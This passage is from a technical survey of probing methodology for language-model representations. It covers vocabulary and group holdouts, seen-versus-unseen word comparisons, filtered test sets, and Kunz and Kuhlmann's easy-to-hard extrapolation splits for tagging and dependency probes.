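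| The representation contains at least a certain amount of information | Label uncertainty minus the best probe's cross-entropy | Accuracy, as a check on the probabilities |
| A linear probe can extract the property | Usable information for linear probes | Result for a more flexible family |
| A layer adds something to the word vectors | Conditional probing | Variation between runs |
| A probe can learn the property from few examples | Online code length | Block sizes and code length on a control task |
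| One representation is better for simple and complex probes alike | Accuracy-complexity frontier | How the study measures complexity |
| A probe predicts a numerical property better than a control | Probe error reduction | Both errors in their original units |

Selectivity can accompany most of these, provided the control task meets the conditions set out earlier.

Recent work has not settled on one measure. Studies of detectors and of reasoning often report AUROC, while Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy, selectivity and a cross-entropy bound. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares representations using usable information, including its conditional form. Code-length probes appear in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with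 Varied Explanations* (2026). Both describe the online and variational codes and cite Voita and Titov.

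## Measuring memorisation with held-out words and groups

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. To measure how much it actually memorises on the real task, researchers keep the real labels and check whether the probe does worse on words or groups of examples that were absent from its training data.

### Splitting the vocabulary

The simplest method is to divide the vocabulary in two, train the probe on words from one part and test it on words from the other. A probe that has only memorised the labels of its training words cannot use them to label the test words. Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, did this with systems that translated French into Italian, German or English. They probed for the number and gender of nouns and adjectives and the tense of verbs, and compared the static word embeddings that enter the encoder (the part of the system that processes the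 source sentence) with the contextual states that leave it.

In a trial run, Bisazza and Tump showed that probes can score well by memorising words, which is why training and test words had to be kept separate. They assigned a made-up binary feature to a random half of the vocabulary and let the same words occur in training and testing. From the embeddings, a linear probe predicted this feature with 86% accuracy and a non-linear probe with 98%. They then randomly divided the 30,000 words into two sets of 15,000, trained on tokens of the first set, tested on tokens of the second, and averaged the results over five such divisions. With the words separated, probes on the embeddings predicted the real properties no better than always choosing the most common label, while probes on the contextual states clearly beat that baseline. An earlier study that used the same words in training and testing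 had found the embeddings only slightly worse than the first layer of contextual states, and memorised labels may explain part of that result.

Separating word forms isn't always enough to rule out memorisation, because a language model's vocabulary can contain "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a leading space as three entries with similar vectors. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes vocabulary vectors for word categories. Under a random split, 37% of the positive test entries had a variant of the same word in the training data. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median balanced accuracy for the fully trained Pythia-160M from 0.874 to 0.841. Accuracy on one category fell to 0.500, which is chance, so the probe's earlier success on that category came entirely from variants.

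When the examples are pairs of words, both words must be on the same side of the split. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) therefore discards every pair with one word in the training vocabulary and one in the test vocabulary. This can remove a large share of the data. If 80% of the words go to training and the pairs are random, 32% of the pairs are discarded, leaving 64% for training and 4% for testing.

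Holding out words is harder with contextual representations, because the network computes them from whole sentences. Nearly every English sentence contains "the", "of" or a full stop, so any two normal sets of sentences will share words. Bisazza and Tump left the sentences intact and trained the probe only at the positions of training words. But a word's contextual vector also carries information about the neighbouring words, some of which belong to the test vocabulary, and nobody knows how much this matters.

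A researcher could also split the sentences as usual and score only the test words that are missing from the training data. These are mostly rare words, such as names and technical terms, and they may be harder to tag for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Comparing them with familiar words therefore mixes the effect of memorisation with the effect of this extra difficulty.

### Seen and unseen words of equal rarity

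Rosa and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, remove the difference in rarity by creating both groups of words in the same way:

1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves.
2. Train the probe on the first half only.
3. Call a word "seen" if it occurs in the first half but not the second, and "unseen" if it occurs in the second but not the first.
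4. Compute the probe's accuracy on the test set separately for seen and unseen words, and ignore all other words.
5. Repeat with new random halves and pool the results.

The difference between accuracy on seen words and accuracy on unseen words measures memorisation. The words are split in half at random, so seen and unseen words are equally rare and difficult on average. A probe that reads the part of speech from the representation should do equally well on both.

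The price is that the method selects hardly any common words. A word that occurs in n training sentences counts as seen only if all n of them fall into the first half. Each does so with a probability of one half, so

P(seen) ≈ (1/2)ⁿ

and P(unseen) is the same. (The exact values are slightly lower, because the halves have a fixed size, and they are zero for a word that occurs in more than half of the sentences.) The chance of selection as either seen or unseen is twice this value.

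| Training sentences that contain the word | Chance of selection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.0002% |

Rosa and colleagues tried the method on a Czech-to-English translation system. They probed its static word embeddings and its encoder's contextual output for parts of speech, with ten random splits per setting. The accuracies below are for the smallest and largest training sets.

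| Representation | Probe | 50 sentences: seen / unseen | Gap | 30,000 sentences: seen / unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Linear | 98.5 / 74.3 | 24.1 | 93.5 / 88.0 | 5.4 |
| Static | MLP | 98.5 / 76.6 | 21.8 | 98.4 / 94.2 | 4.1 |
| Contextual | Linear | 90.5 / 87.3 | 3.3 | 95.8 / 95.9 | 0.0 |
| Contextual | MLP | 97.7 / 93.3 | 4.4 | 97.7 / 96.1 | 1.6 |

(Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the accuracies.)

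Memorisation is strongest with static embeddings, where every token of a word has the same vector. It shrinks as the training set grows, and the linear probe shows none when it is trained on contextual states with the largest training set.

Accuracy on unseen words is at least as informative as the gap. On contextual states with 30,000 sentences, the MLP beats the linear probe by 1.9 points on seen words but by only 0.2 on unseen ones, so nearly all of its advantage comes from memorisation. On static embeddings, it leads by 6.2 points on unseen words, where recalling a word's label cannot help, so it must be using non-linear structure in the embeddings. Its gap of 4.1 points shows that it also memorises. Overall accuracy would not distinguish these two cases.

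Part of the trend across training sizes may come from the choice of words. A word that occurs in one sentence in a thousand will usually be missing from a training set of 50 sentences, and the method can still select it if it appears once. In 30,000 sentences, the same word occurs about 30 times and is almost never selected. The 24.1-point gap at 50 sentences was therefore measured on fairly ordinary words, and the 5.4-point gap at 30,000 only on rare ones.

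For the same reason, a gap of zero does not show that a probe memorises nothing. Frequent words make up most of any text, so a probe gets the most practice with them. Rosa and colleagues consider this acceptable for very frequent words such as prepositions, which the network itself probably treats as special cases, but regard the lack of medium-frequency nouns and verbs as a shortcoming.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses a design that also works for frequent words, provided they belong to more than one class. It trains a separate probe for each word, for example to distinguish the noun "walk" from the verb "walk". Because every example contains the same word, the probe cannot use word identity to predict the label. The baseline shuffles the labels within each word. The design does not work for words like "the" or "dogs", each of which nearly always has a single part of speech.

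### Untrained encoders and small training sets

Shrinking a probe's training set can expose memorisation, since a probe trained on few examples has few labels to recall. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and untrained encoders while reducing the probe's training data to 10% and 1%. The encoders were LSTMs, recurrent networks that transformers have since largely replaced, and the probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, which uses 1,327 detailed labels that describe how a word combines with those around it. The table shows accuracies for the first layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences, the same layer of an untrained encoder, and a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent label.

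| Task | Probe's training data | Trained | Untrained | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 96.7 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 96.0 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.0 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained encoder scores within three points of the trained one in tagging. It also beats the lookup table, by 13.8 points on supertags, so the probe must be using more than the word itself. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe also recovers the neighbouring words and memorises which combinations go with which label. With 1% of the data, few combinations recur, and the untrained encoder scores below the lookup table.

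They tested the suspicion by training probes to name the words before and after a given position, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained encoder did better at this than every trained one. Trained encoders therefore tag more accurately even though they preserve less of the information a probe could memorise, so memorised combinations are an unlikely explanation for their lead. The test does not show how much of the trained encoders' own 96.7% comes from memorisation. Seen/unseen methods are hard to use when a probe may memorise combinations rather than words, but researchers can still repeat the experiment with 1% of the data.

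### Removing repeated items from the test set

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, instead removed test items that a probe could label from memory because the same item occurs in training with only one label. They searched for these items in 17 datasets for edge probing, a group of tasks in which a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases. They then compared BERT and RoBERTa with copies that had random weights.

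These accuracies are for MLP probes on BERT. Those for the full test sets are calculated from the accuracies after filtering and the percentage drops in the paper.

| Task | Items removed | Full test set: trained / random | Filtered test set: trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1% | 97.1 / 82.9 | 84.3 / 48.8 |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 70.5% | 89.3 / 59.7 | 84.6 / 38.5 |
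| Dependency labels (Penn Treebank) | 62.2% | 93.1 / 65.2 | 86.9 / 44.1 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68.0% | 90.1 / 82.2 | 86.7 / 80.1 |
| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 3.4% | 65.5 / 26.1 | 65.0 / 26.0 |

In the first three tasks, the random encoder loses far more than the trained one, so its probes had relied more on memorisation. This was true in 11 of the 17 datasets overall. Class imbalance was another bias. In the OntoNotes coreference data, 78% of the test pairs do not corefer, so a probe can do well by usually predicting "no". After Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the two classes, BERT scored 85.9% and its random copy 73.1%.

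Filtering does not always widen the gap between trained and random encoders. When the task is to predict whether two words are linked, the trained encoder's lead shrinks slightly, from 7.8 to 6.7 points, and with a linear probe the random RoBERTa scores higher than the trained one, 64.2% to 63.9%. Most of these experiments also showed a difference without filtering. Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute the similar scores of trained and random encoders in earlier work largely to biased test data, but in their own tagging experiment BERT already led by 14 points on the full test set.

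The filter also probably removes more words than its definition implies. If 97.1% of the test words in the Penn Treebank had only one tag in training, a lookup table would tag nearly all of them correctly, but Zhang and Bowman's lookup table reaches only 89.9% accuracy on the same corpus. The 97.1% figure is closer to the share of test words that occur in training at all. The filtered test set would then contain only unseen words, about 1,600 of the original 57,000, and these are the unrepresentative rare words that Rosa and colleagues wanted to avoid. The comparison between encoders is still fair because both are tested on the same words, but 84.3% does not estimate how well BERT's representations support tagging in general.

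Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether code length is needed once the test data are clean. For a simple probe and a large dataset, the code length is approximately the number of bits needed to encode the labels under the best-fitting probe, plus a term that depends only on the number of weights and examples. That term is the same for a trained and a random encoder, so comparing code lengths would amount to comparing cross-entropies. This argument holds for that idealised code, but the length of Voita and Titov's online code also grows with every error the probe makes while it still has few examples, and Zhang and Bowman found the largest differences at that stage.

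### From words to groups

A probe may recognise a person, country, document or author instead of the target property. The remedy is to put all examples from the same group on one side of the train-test split.

The seen/unseen comparison also applies here. In the earlier example of 40 countries, half had mostly true statements and half had mostly false ones. A researcher could train a probe on statements about ten random countries from each half, then test it on new statements about all 40.

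| What the probe can read | Countries seen in training | Other countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Country | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Wording | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The gap is enough to detect the country probe without random labels, but not the wording probe. A group split removes only the cues that are specific to a group, and "is in" and "lies in" occur with every country.

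Studies from the last year show how much the split can matter. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses questions about scientists to compare methods for detecting a language model's hallucinations. A random split puts questions about the same scientist in both the training and test sets. The table gives AUROC under this split and under a split by person, for an MLP probe and a second method called exact perturbation.

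| Model | MLP: random split | MLP: split by person | Perturbation: random split | Perturbation: split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.904 | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Mistral | 0.867 | 0.681 | 0.846 | 0.824 |
| Qwen | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.887 | 0.861 |

The two methods look about equally good with a random split, and the MLP is ahead for Mistral. When the data is split by person, the MLP trails the other method by 0.14 to 0.15 on every model, apparently because it had learned which scientists the model gets wrong.

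In other data, grouping hardly changes the score. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trains probes on positions within long sequences, where neighbouring positions have similar labels. The median R² was 0.986 on randomly held-out positions, 0.970 on a later stretch of the sequence, and 0.976 on new sequences. For one kind of sequence, however, R² fell steadily as a parameter of the process increased, and this was visible only with the two stricter splits.

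Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, the probe usually gave a test text the memorised label of its near-copy in the training set, which was wrong. Its accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, well below chance, and rose to 56% when pairs stayed together. A researcher who used the random split to pick the best layer could easily have picked the wrong one.

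### Holding out countries and centuries

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used group holdouts to test the claim in its title. Linear probes on Llama 2 models predicted the coordinates of places, and the dates of people, artworks and headlines, from the names alone. For places around the world, probes on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91.

A linear probe could predict towns' coordinates with a high R² even if the model had no map. Suppose the model's representations contained only one feature per country, such as "is in France". The probe could learn France's average latitude as the weight of that feature and do the same for every other country. It would then place each town at the centre of its country, which is enough for a high R², but the coordinates would come from the probe's training labels.

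Holding out a whole group of places helps distinguish a model that represents location itself from one that only represents features such as "is in France". If the training data contain no French places, the probe cannot learn a weight for that feature. If it relies on such features, it should put all French places near the same default point. If the model represents location itself, the probe can apply what it learned from other places. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year at a time, and measured proximity error. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. They scored dates the same way. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better. The results for the largest model are averages over all the held-out groups.

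| Data | What they held out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When countries are held out, the error more than doubles but stays far from 0.5, so country membership alone cannot explain the result. The probes tended to place a held-out country in the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that the model may instead have features for larger regions. For example, a feature for Western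 Europe would put French towns near German and Spanish ones even if the model had no finer map.

Holding out groups barely raises the error for dates, although a held-out century usually has neighbours on both sides, and a broad feature such as "medieval" could also help the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole types of entity, such as all books. This raised the error for art and entertainment from 0.159 to 0.271, a much larger increase than from holding out a decade. The same probe can pass one group holdout and do badly on another, so a study has to say which groups it held out and why a probe might have relied on them.

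New York is the weakest case, with an error of 0.433 for held-out boroughs. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using predictors trained only on the spelling of each name, represented as counts of short letter sequences. For world places, spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61, well below the probes' 0.88 to 0.91. For New York, it gives 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37), while the probes score 0.22 on the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.36 on the largest.

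The New York split already kept all places in one complex, such as a housing project, on the same side. Garg suggests that spelling still works because place names contain borough names and numbers that many complexes share. In the art and entertainment data, where the split keeps each creator's works together, spelling scores only 0.16, while the probes score 0.79 to 0.89. Garg also computed the confidence intervals for these two datasets by resampling whole complexes and creators, because a hundred places in ten complexes provide less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated places.

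## Building a test that is harder than the training data

Holding out words or groups exposes a probe that has memorised their labels, but not one whose shortcut also works for new words. Suppose a tagging probe has learned that a word after "the" is usually a noun. It will tag "wolves" correctly in "the wolves ran" even if "wolves" never occurred in its training data, because a word's contextual vector can reveal the word before it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much of this information BERT and ELMo provide. A year later they proposed training the probe on easy examples and testing it on hard ones, where simple shortcuts should fail.

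### Neighbouring words in a single vector

The 2020 study uses Zhang and Bowman's test, in which a probe identifies a neighbouring word from among 8,282 word types. The study trains a separate probe for each distance of up to three words. The probes are MLPs with 64 hidden units and have 43,124 training examples. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Representation | The word itself | Previous word | Next word | Two words away | Three words away |
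|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer for each distance | 84.8 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| ELMo, context-free word vectors | 85.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 81.5 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 72.9 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 10.1 |

Kunz and Kuhlmann treat a probe's accuracy on the word itself as an upper bound, and for BERT, accuracy on the next word is almost three quarters of that bound. The figures are conservative because a probe that answers "dog" instead of "dogs" gets no credit, although "dog" would be almost as useful for many tasks.

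From this they derive the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns its task using nothing but the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that a study claiming to find linguistic structure in a representation should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual controls cannot. Knowing the neighbours doesn't help with the random labels of a control task, so a probe that tags words by their neighbours gains accuracy on the real task alone, and its selectivity goes up. Context-free word vectors are no better as a baseline, since they contain little information about the neighbours. An untrained encoder does mix the neighbours in, but a trained one could still beat it by storing them in a more usable form. (This is less likely for Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs, where the untrained encoder preserved the neighbours best.)

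The hypothesis also suggests another explanation for the well-known finding that probes tag parts of speech best from lower layers and predict syntactic relations best from middle ones. Some earlier studies compared this order to the stages of a traditional language-processing system, but it could arise simply because syntactic relations require more distant context. In BERT, probes recover a word's direct neighbours best from layers 2 and 3, and recover words two steps away best from layer 6.

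Kunz and Kuhlmann also tried restricting the probe. They compared BERT's layer 6 with its context-free layer 0 on two tasks, predicting dependency labels and deciding whether two words are linked. Layer 0 was ahead with up to 1,024 training examples for the labels and up to 512 for the links. If layer 6 encoded these relations directly, its lead should have been largest when the probe had few examples. A brief look at the errors suggested that probes on layer 0 learn the simplest relations faster, such as that between a noun and "the".

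With ELMo, even the length of the vectors affected how fast the probe learned. Layer 1 beat the word vectors at every training size until Kunz and Kuhlmann appended a copy of each word vector to itself. The copy adds no information and hardly changed the final accuracy (72.9% instead of 72.7%, against 85.7% for layer 1), but with up to 2,048 training examples, the doubled vectors beat layer 1. Comparisons based on how fast a probe learns, such as the online code, should therefore use vectors of equal length.

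### Splitting the data by hardness

Limiting hidden units or training examples leaves researchers guessing which rules the probe can still learn. Kunz and Kuhlmann instead limited the content of the training data in their 2021 study, so that they knew what the probe had not seen. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a hardness score m, with higher values m(e) for harder examples e.
2. Choose two split points, m₁ and m₂. Examples with m(e) < m₁ are easy, and examples with m(e) > m₂ are hard.
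3. Train a probe on the easy examples from the training sentences.
4. Test it on the hard examples from the test sentences.
5. Train another probe of the same design on all the training examples, and test it on the same hard examples.

The extrapolation probe is not trained on the examples between the two split points, so the distance m₂ − m₁ controls how far the test data is from the training data.

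The fifth step is the hard-set control run. Unlike a control task, it uses only real labels. The following invented results show why it is necessary.

| What happens | Ordinary test | Hard set, trained on all data | Hard set, trained on easy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe extrapolates | 95% | 90% | 88% |
| The probe needs hard examples in training | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| The hard set is hard for both probes | 95% | 52% | 50% |

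Without the middle column of accuracies, the last two rows would look the same because both show a fall from 95% to 50%. A researcher can conclude that the probe trained on easy data has failed to extrapolate only if the control run does well. If both probes do badly, the test examples may be ambiguous, badly labelled or too difficult for this kind of probe, so Kunz and Kuhlmann draw no conclusion about extrapolation.

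The two probes also differ in how much training data they have. To see how much this matters, Kunz and Kuhlmann randomly removed half of the ordinary training set, and accuracy fell by at most one point. A large gap in accuracy between the probes therefore needs another explanation, though the difference in training data could explain a gap of one or two points.

### Six hardness scores

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested six scores. Here, w is the word, t is its correct label and h is its representation (or the representations of both words, in dependency labelling).

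- **Sentence length**, for both tasks: m(e) = |s|, the number of words in the sentence that the example comes from.
- **Arc length**, for dependency labels: m(e) = |j − k|, where j and k are the positions of the two linked words.
- **Tag proportion**, for tagging: m(e) = 1 − f(w, t), where f(w, t) is the share of the word's training tokens that have the tag t.
- **Most frequent tag**, for tagging: m(e) = 0 if t is the word's most frequent tag in the training data, and 1 otherwise.
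- **Speed of learning**, for both tasks: m(e) = 1/(c + 1), where c is the number of times that partly trained probes label the example correctly.
- **Sample loss**, for both tasks: m(e) = −(1/10) Σ log qᵣ(t | h), the loss on the example averaged over ten fully trained probes q₁ to q₁₀.

Examples with the same label can differ in arc length. In "dogs run", the subject is next to its verb, so the arc has length 1. In "the dogs that my neighbour adopted last year run", "dogs" is the second word and "run" is the ninth, so the arc has length 7.

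To measure how quickly examples are learned, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained ten probes with different random seeds and checked their predictions after 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 updates, each based on 64 examples. The probes can thus label an example correctly up to 70 times. Its score is 1 if no probe ever labels it correctly, and 1/71, about 0.014, if every probe is right at every checkpoint. The exact formula hardly matters, because the split depends on percentiles and any formula that falls as the number of correct predictions rises ranks the examples in the same order.

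Kunz and Kuhlmann based the split points for sentence length on a readability classification from 1949. It rates sentences of fewer than 17 words as "fairly easy" or easier, a level that 88% of adults in that work understood, and sentences of more than 29 words as "very difficult", which only 4.5% understood. For the other scores, m₁ is the median and m₂ the 75th percentile, except for the most frequent tag, which has only two values. They also tried the median and 75th percentile for sentence length, which are 23 and 34 words.

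When scores are whole numbers, strict inequalities can make a split more extreme than it sounds. The median arc length is 2 and the 75th percentile is 4, so the easy set contains only arcs of length 1, between adjacent words, and the hard set contains only arcs of length 5 or more.

### A word with two tags

The two tagging scores differ more than one would expect from their definitions. Suppose "run" occurs ten times in the training data, seven times as a verb and three times as a noun. The table also includes two other words for comparison.

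| Test word | Tags in training | Correct tag | Score by tag proportion | Score by most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | 7 verb, 3 noun | verb | 0.3 | 0 |
| run | 7 verb, 3 noun | noun | 0.7 | 1 |
| round | 4 adjective, 3 noun, 3 verb | adjective | 0.6 | 0 |
| wolves | none | noun | 1 | 1 |

An example can be hard by tag proportion even when the word has its most frequent tag. If m₂ were 0.25, "run" would count as hard both as a noun and as a verb. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's data, about half of the examples that were hard by this score had the word's most frequent tag, so a probe could label them correctly from memory.

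The most-frequent-tag score rules this out for familiar words. A probe that recalls each word's most frequent tag is right on every easy example and wrong on every hard one. It also fits its training data perfectly, because each word in the easy set has only one tag (unless two tags are tied for most frequent). Hewitt and Liang's control task also gives each word a single tag.

A study should report both probes' accuracies, as with selectivity, because the gap between them is not enough by itself. If the control probe, like this memorising probe, predicts only each word's most common tag, adding the three nouns to its training data changes nothing, since "verb" is still the most common tag for "run". Both probes then score 0% on the familiar words in the hard set, and the gap is zero.

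Kunz and Kuhlmann give unfamiliar words such as "wolves" a tag-proportion score of 1. The most-frequent-tag formula, read literally, does the same, because a word that never appears in training has no most frequent tag there. With only 1,000 training sentences, there may be many such words. Suppose 120 of 1,000 test words are unfamiliar and another 50 are familiar words with an unusual tag. Unfamiliar words then make up 71% of the hard set. If a memorising probe guesses "noun" for all of them and is right 40% of the time, it scores 28% on the hard set without using context. Reporting separate scores for unfamiliar and familiar words would avoid this problem.

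### The results on BERT

The table compares both runs on the hard set with the ordinary test, in which Kunz and Kuhlmann trained and tested on the full datasets.

| Hardness score | Task | Trained on all data | Trained on easy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Tagging | Close to the ordinary test | Mostly 1–2 points below the control run, never more than 3 |
| Arc length | Dependency labels | Up to 85% | At most 46%, or 62% with a softer split |
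| Most frequent tag | Tagging | 11–35 points below the ordinary test | 23–42 points below the ordinary test |
| Tag proportion | Tagging | Slightly better than with most frequent tag | Clearly better than with most frequent tag |
| Speed of learning | Both | About as good as the ordinary test | Largest drop from the control run |
| Sample loss | Both | Lowest of all the control runs | Tagging: mostly close to the control run; labels: clearly below it |

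Sentence length barely affects tagging, which is unsurprising because long sentences still contain many easy words and short ones can contain difficult constructions. The smaller training set may explain much of the remaining difference. Dependency labels depend on more of the sentence, and for these the extrapolation probe scored up to 8 points below the ordinary test on the readability split. The percentile split had a smaller effect, although its hard sentences are longer. Removing sentences of 17 to 22 words from the training data therefore seems to matter more than lengthening the test sentences.

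#### Arc length

Arc length makes a much bigger difference. At their best layers, the probe trained on adjacent words is 39 points less accurate on long arcs than the control probe. Kunz and Kuhlmann then raised m₁ from 2 to 3, which added arcs of length 2 to the training data. The best accuracy rose from 46% to 62%, even though the hard set still contained only arcs of length 5 or more.

They conclude that this test provides no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge from the representations. Their results don't require such a strong conclusion. In their general discussion, they note that extrapolation accuracy stays above random guessing for all the scores, which suggests that the probes do extract something useful.

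The gap may also partly reflect labels that are missing from the easy set. In "cats and dogs", their annotation scheme links "dogs" directly to "cats" with the label for coordination, and the arc has length 2 because "and" stands between them. A probe trained only on adjacent words has hardly any examples of coordination to learn from and cannot be expected to predict it for long arcs. Adding arcs of length 2 supplies these examples, which may account for some of the 16-point improvement. The control run can't distinguish this cause from a failure to extrapolate, because its training data contain all the labels. A researcher can do so by counting how often each label occurs in the easy set and scoring the rare ones separately.

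Another possible explanation is that the probe relies on neighbouring words. When two linked words are adjacent, each can often be identified from the other's vector, so a probe can learn which labels go with typical word pairs. This pattern no longer applies when a subject is seven words from its verb, because the subject has other neighbours. The low accuracy on long arcs fits this explanation, but Kunz and Kuhlmann did not test it directly.

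#### Usual and unusual tags

With the most-frequent-tag split, accuracy is very low in the first layers and much higher in the later ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the probe relies mainly on the word form in early layers and on more general information in later ones.

The control run suggests that much of the difficulty in the early layers is not a failure to extrapolate. Even with all the training data, the probe scores up to 35 points lower than on the ordinary test. Layer 0 is context-free, so no probe can use it to tell "run" the noun from "run" the verb. The gap between the two runs is largest in the early layers only in relative terms, but the pattern is less clear in percentage points. For example, if accuracy falls from 30% to 20% in one layer and from 80% to 70% in another, both lose ten points, but the first loses a third of its original accuracy and the second an eighth.

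In a follow-up study, *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) used the same distinction to investigate where in the network this information arises, measuring how much each layer adds to the one before it. They expected the information needed for unusual tags to emerge later than that for usual tags, because it requires more context. Kunz's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2024), which includes the study, reports that the largest gains for unusual tags instead came in the first layers, earlier than those for usual tags. This is compatible with the 2021 results. If layer 0 cannot distinguish the two uses of "run", the first layers that mix in context have the most to add, while the usual tag is already available from the word itself.

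#### Scores that depend on a trained probe

Splitting the data by speed of learning produces the largest gap, yet the resulting hard set is barely harder than the ordinary test set. For dependency labels, the control probe did slightly better on the hard set in every layer except layer 0. The failure must therefore come from the training data. If the easy set contains only examples that probes learn within a few updates, it may be missing whole patterns, including some that a probe could learn fairly easily from more examples. A probe can also fit the easy set using only the quickest cues, so training on it doesn't push the probe to learn others.

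The accuracy of probes trained on the easy set kept falling towards the higher layers, whereas syntactic probes usually do best in the middle ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann can't say why without examining which examples are in each set. They regard this as the main weakness of the score.

A more basic problem with sample loss is that it selects the test examples on which fully trained probes had the highest loss, so the hard set contains most of their mistakes. Another probe of the same design, trained on the same data, will make many of the same mistakes. If such a probe is right on 95% of all examples and all its errors fall in the hardest quarter, its accuracy on that quarter is 80%. If it is right on only 75% of all examples, its errors fill the quarter and its accuracy there is zero. Kunz and Kuhlmann say that the method can be seen as circular, because it selects examples that are hard for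 the same kind of probe it then tests. They averaged the losses of ten probes to make the score less dependent on a single one, but all ten had the same design and training data.

In tagging, the extrapolation probe's accuracy on this hard set was usually close to the control probe's. But it collapsed in layers 6 to 8, even though the ordinary and control runs did best in those layers. We can't tell why from the score, because examples with a similar loss may not have anything else in common.

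### Choosing a hardness score

Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend arc length and the most frequent tag. Both are easy to understand and adjust, and the control runs confirm that they select harder examples. When a probe fails, the researcher also knows that its training data lacked words with an unusual tag or links between distant words.

Their reason cannot be the size of the gap. Kunz describes arc length as the most discriminating score for dependency labels, but the 2021 paper reports a larger gap between control and extrapolation for speed of learning. Removing essential patterns from the training data easily produces a large gap, but the gap is informative only if the researcher knows which patterns were removed.

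Kunz also concludes that arbitrary split points do not create a true extrapolation test. Every numerical score has a median and a 75th percentile, whether or not anything about the task changes there. Splitting by most frequent tag gives a natural boundary, because a rule that works on one side fails on the other. Arc length has a natural boundary between adjacent and separated words, but not between lengths 4 and 5, where Kunz and Kuhlmann's hard set begins.

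Both scores can be used for tasks other than the two in the study. The score based on the most frequent tag suits any task that gives each word one of a limited number of labels, such as recognising names or choosing between the senses of a word. For "bank", the easy set might contain only the financial sense and the hard set only the river sense. Arc length suits tasks about pairs of words, such as coreference or finding the words that a negation applies to.

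### Limits of the experiment

The study tests only English BERT base and only MLP probes with a single hidden layer of 64 units, so it doesn't show whether a linear probe would extrapolate better. It might, because linear probes memorised less in several of the experiments described earlier, but a linear probe might also be unable to use a rule that works for long arcs.

The samples of 1,000 sentences are small, though Kunz and Kuhlmann report that preliminary experiments on the full data showed the same trends. Sample size matters most for the tag-based scores, because a word that occurs once in the training data has only one tag there, and that tag may not be its usual one in English.

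The reported accuracies are also somewhat optimistic. Kunz and Kuhlmann measured test accuracy after each of five passes through the training data, kept the best result from each run, and averaged these over ten random seeds. Suppose a probe scores 40%, 46%, 43%, 41% and 38% on the hard set. They would record 46%, but someone without labels for the hard examples wouldn't know to stop after the second pass. This choice may favour the extrapolation probe most, if longer training on easy examples makes it worse on hard ones. In that case, the true gaps are larger than the reported ones. Even a large gap doesn't show that the representation lacks the information, since the probe may have relied on other features.

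### Later uses and criticism

Later studies have mostly applied easy-to-hard splits to questions and reasoning problems instead of grammar. One motive is that people may be able to label only the easy examples reliably. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained probes for truth on easy examples alone and found that this only slightly reduced their performance on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), which includes linear probes among its methods, compares several hardness measures on the same datasets. This guards against a result that depends on a single definition of "hard".

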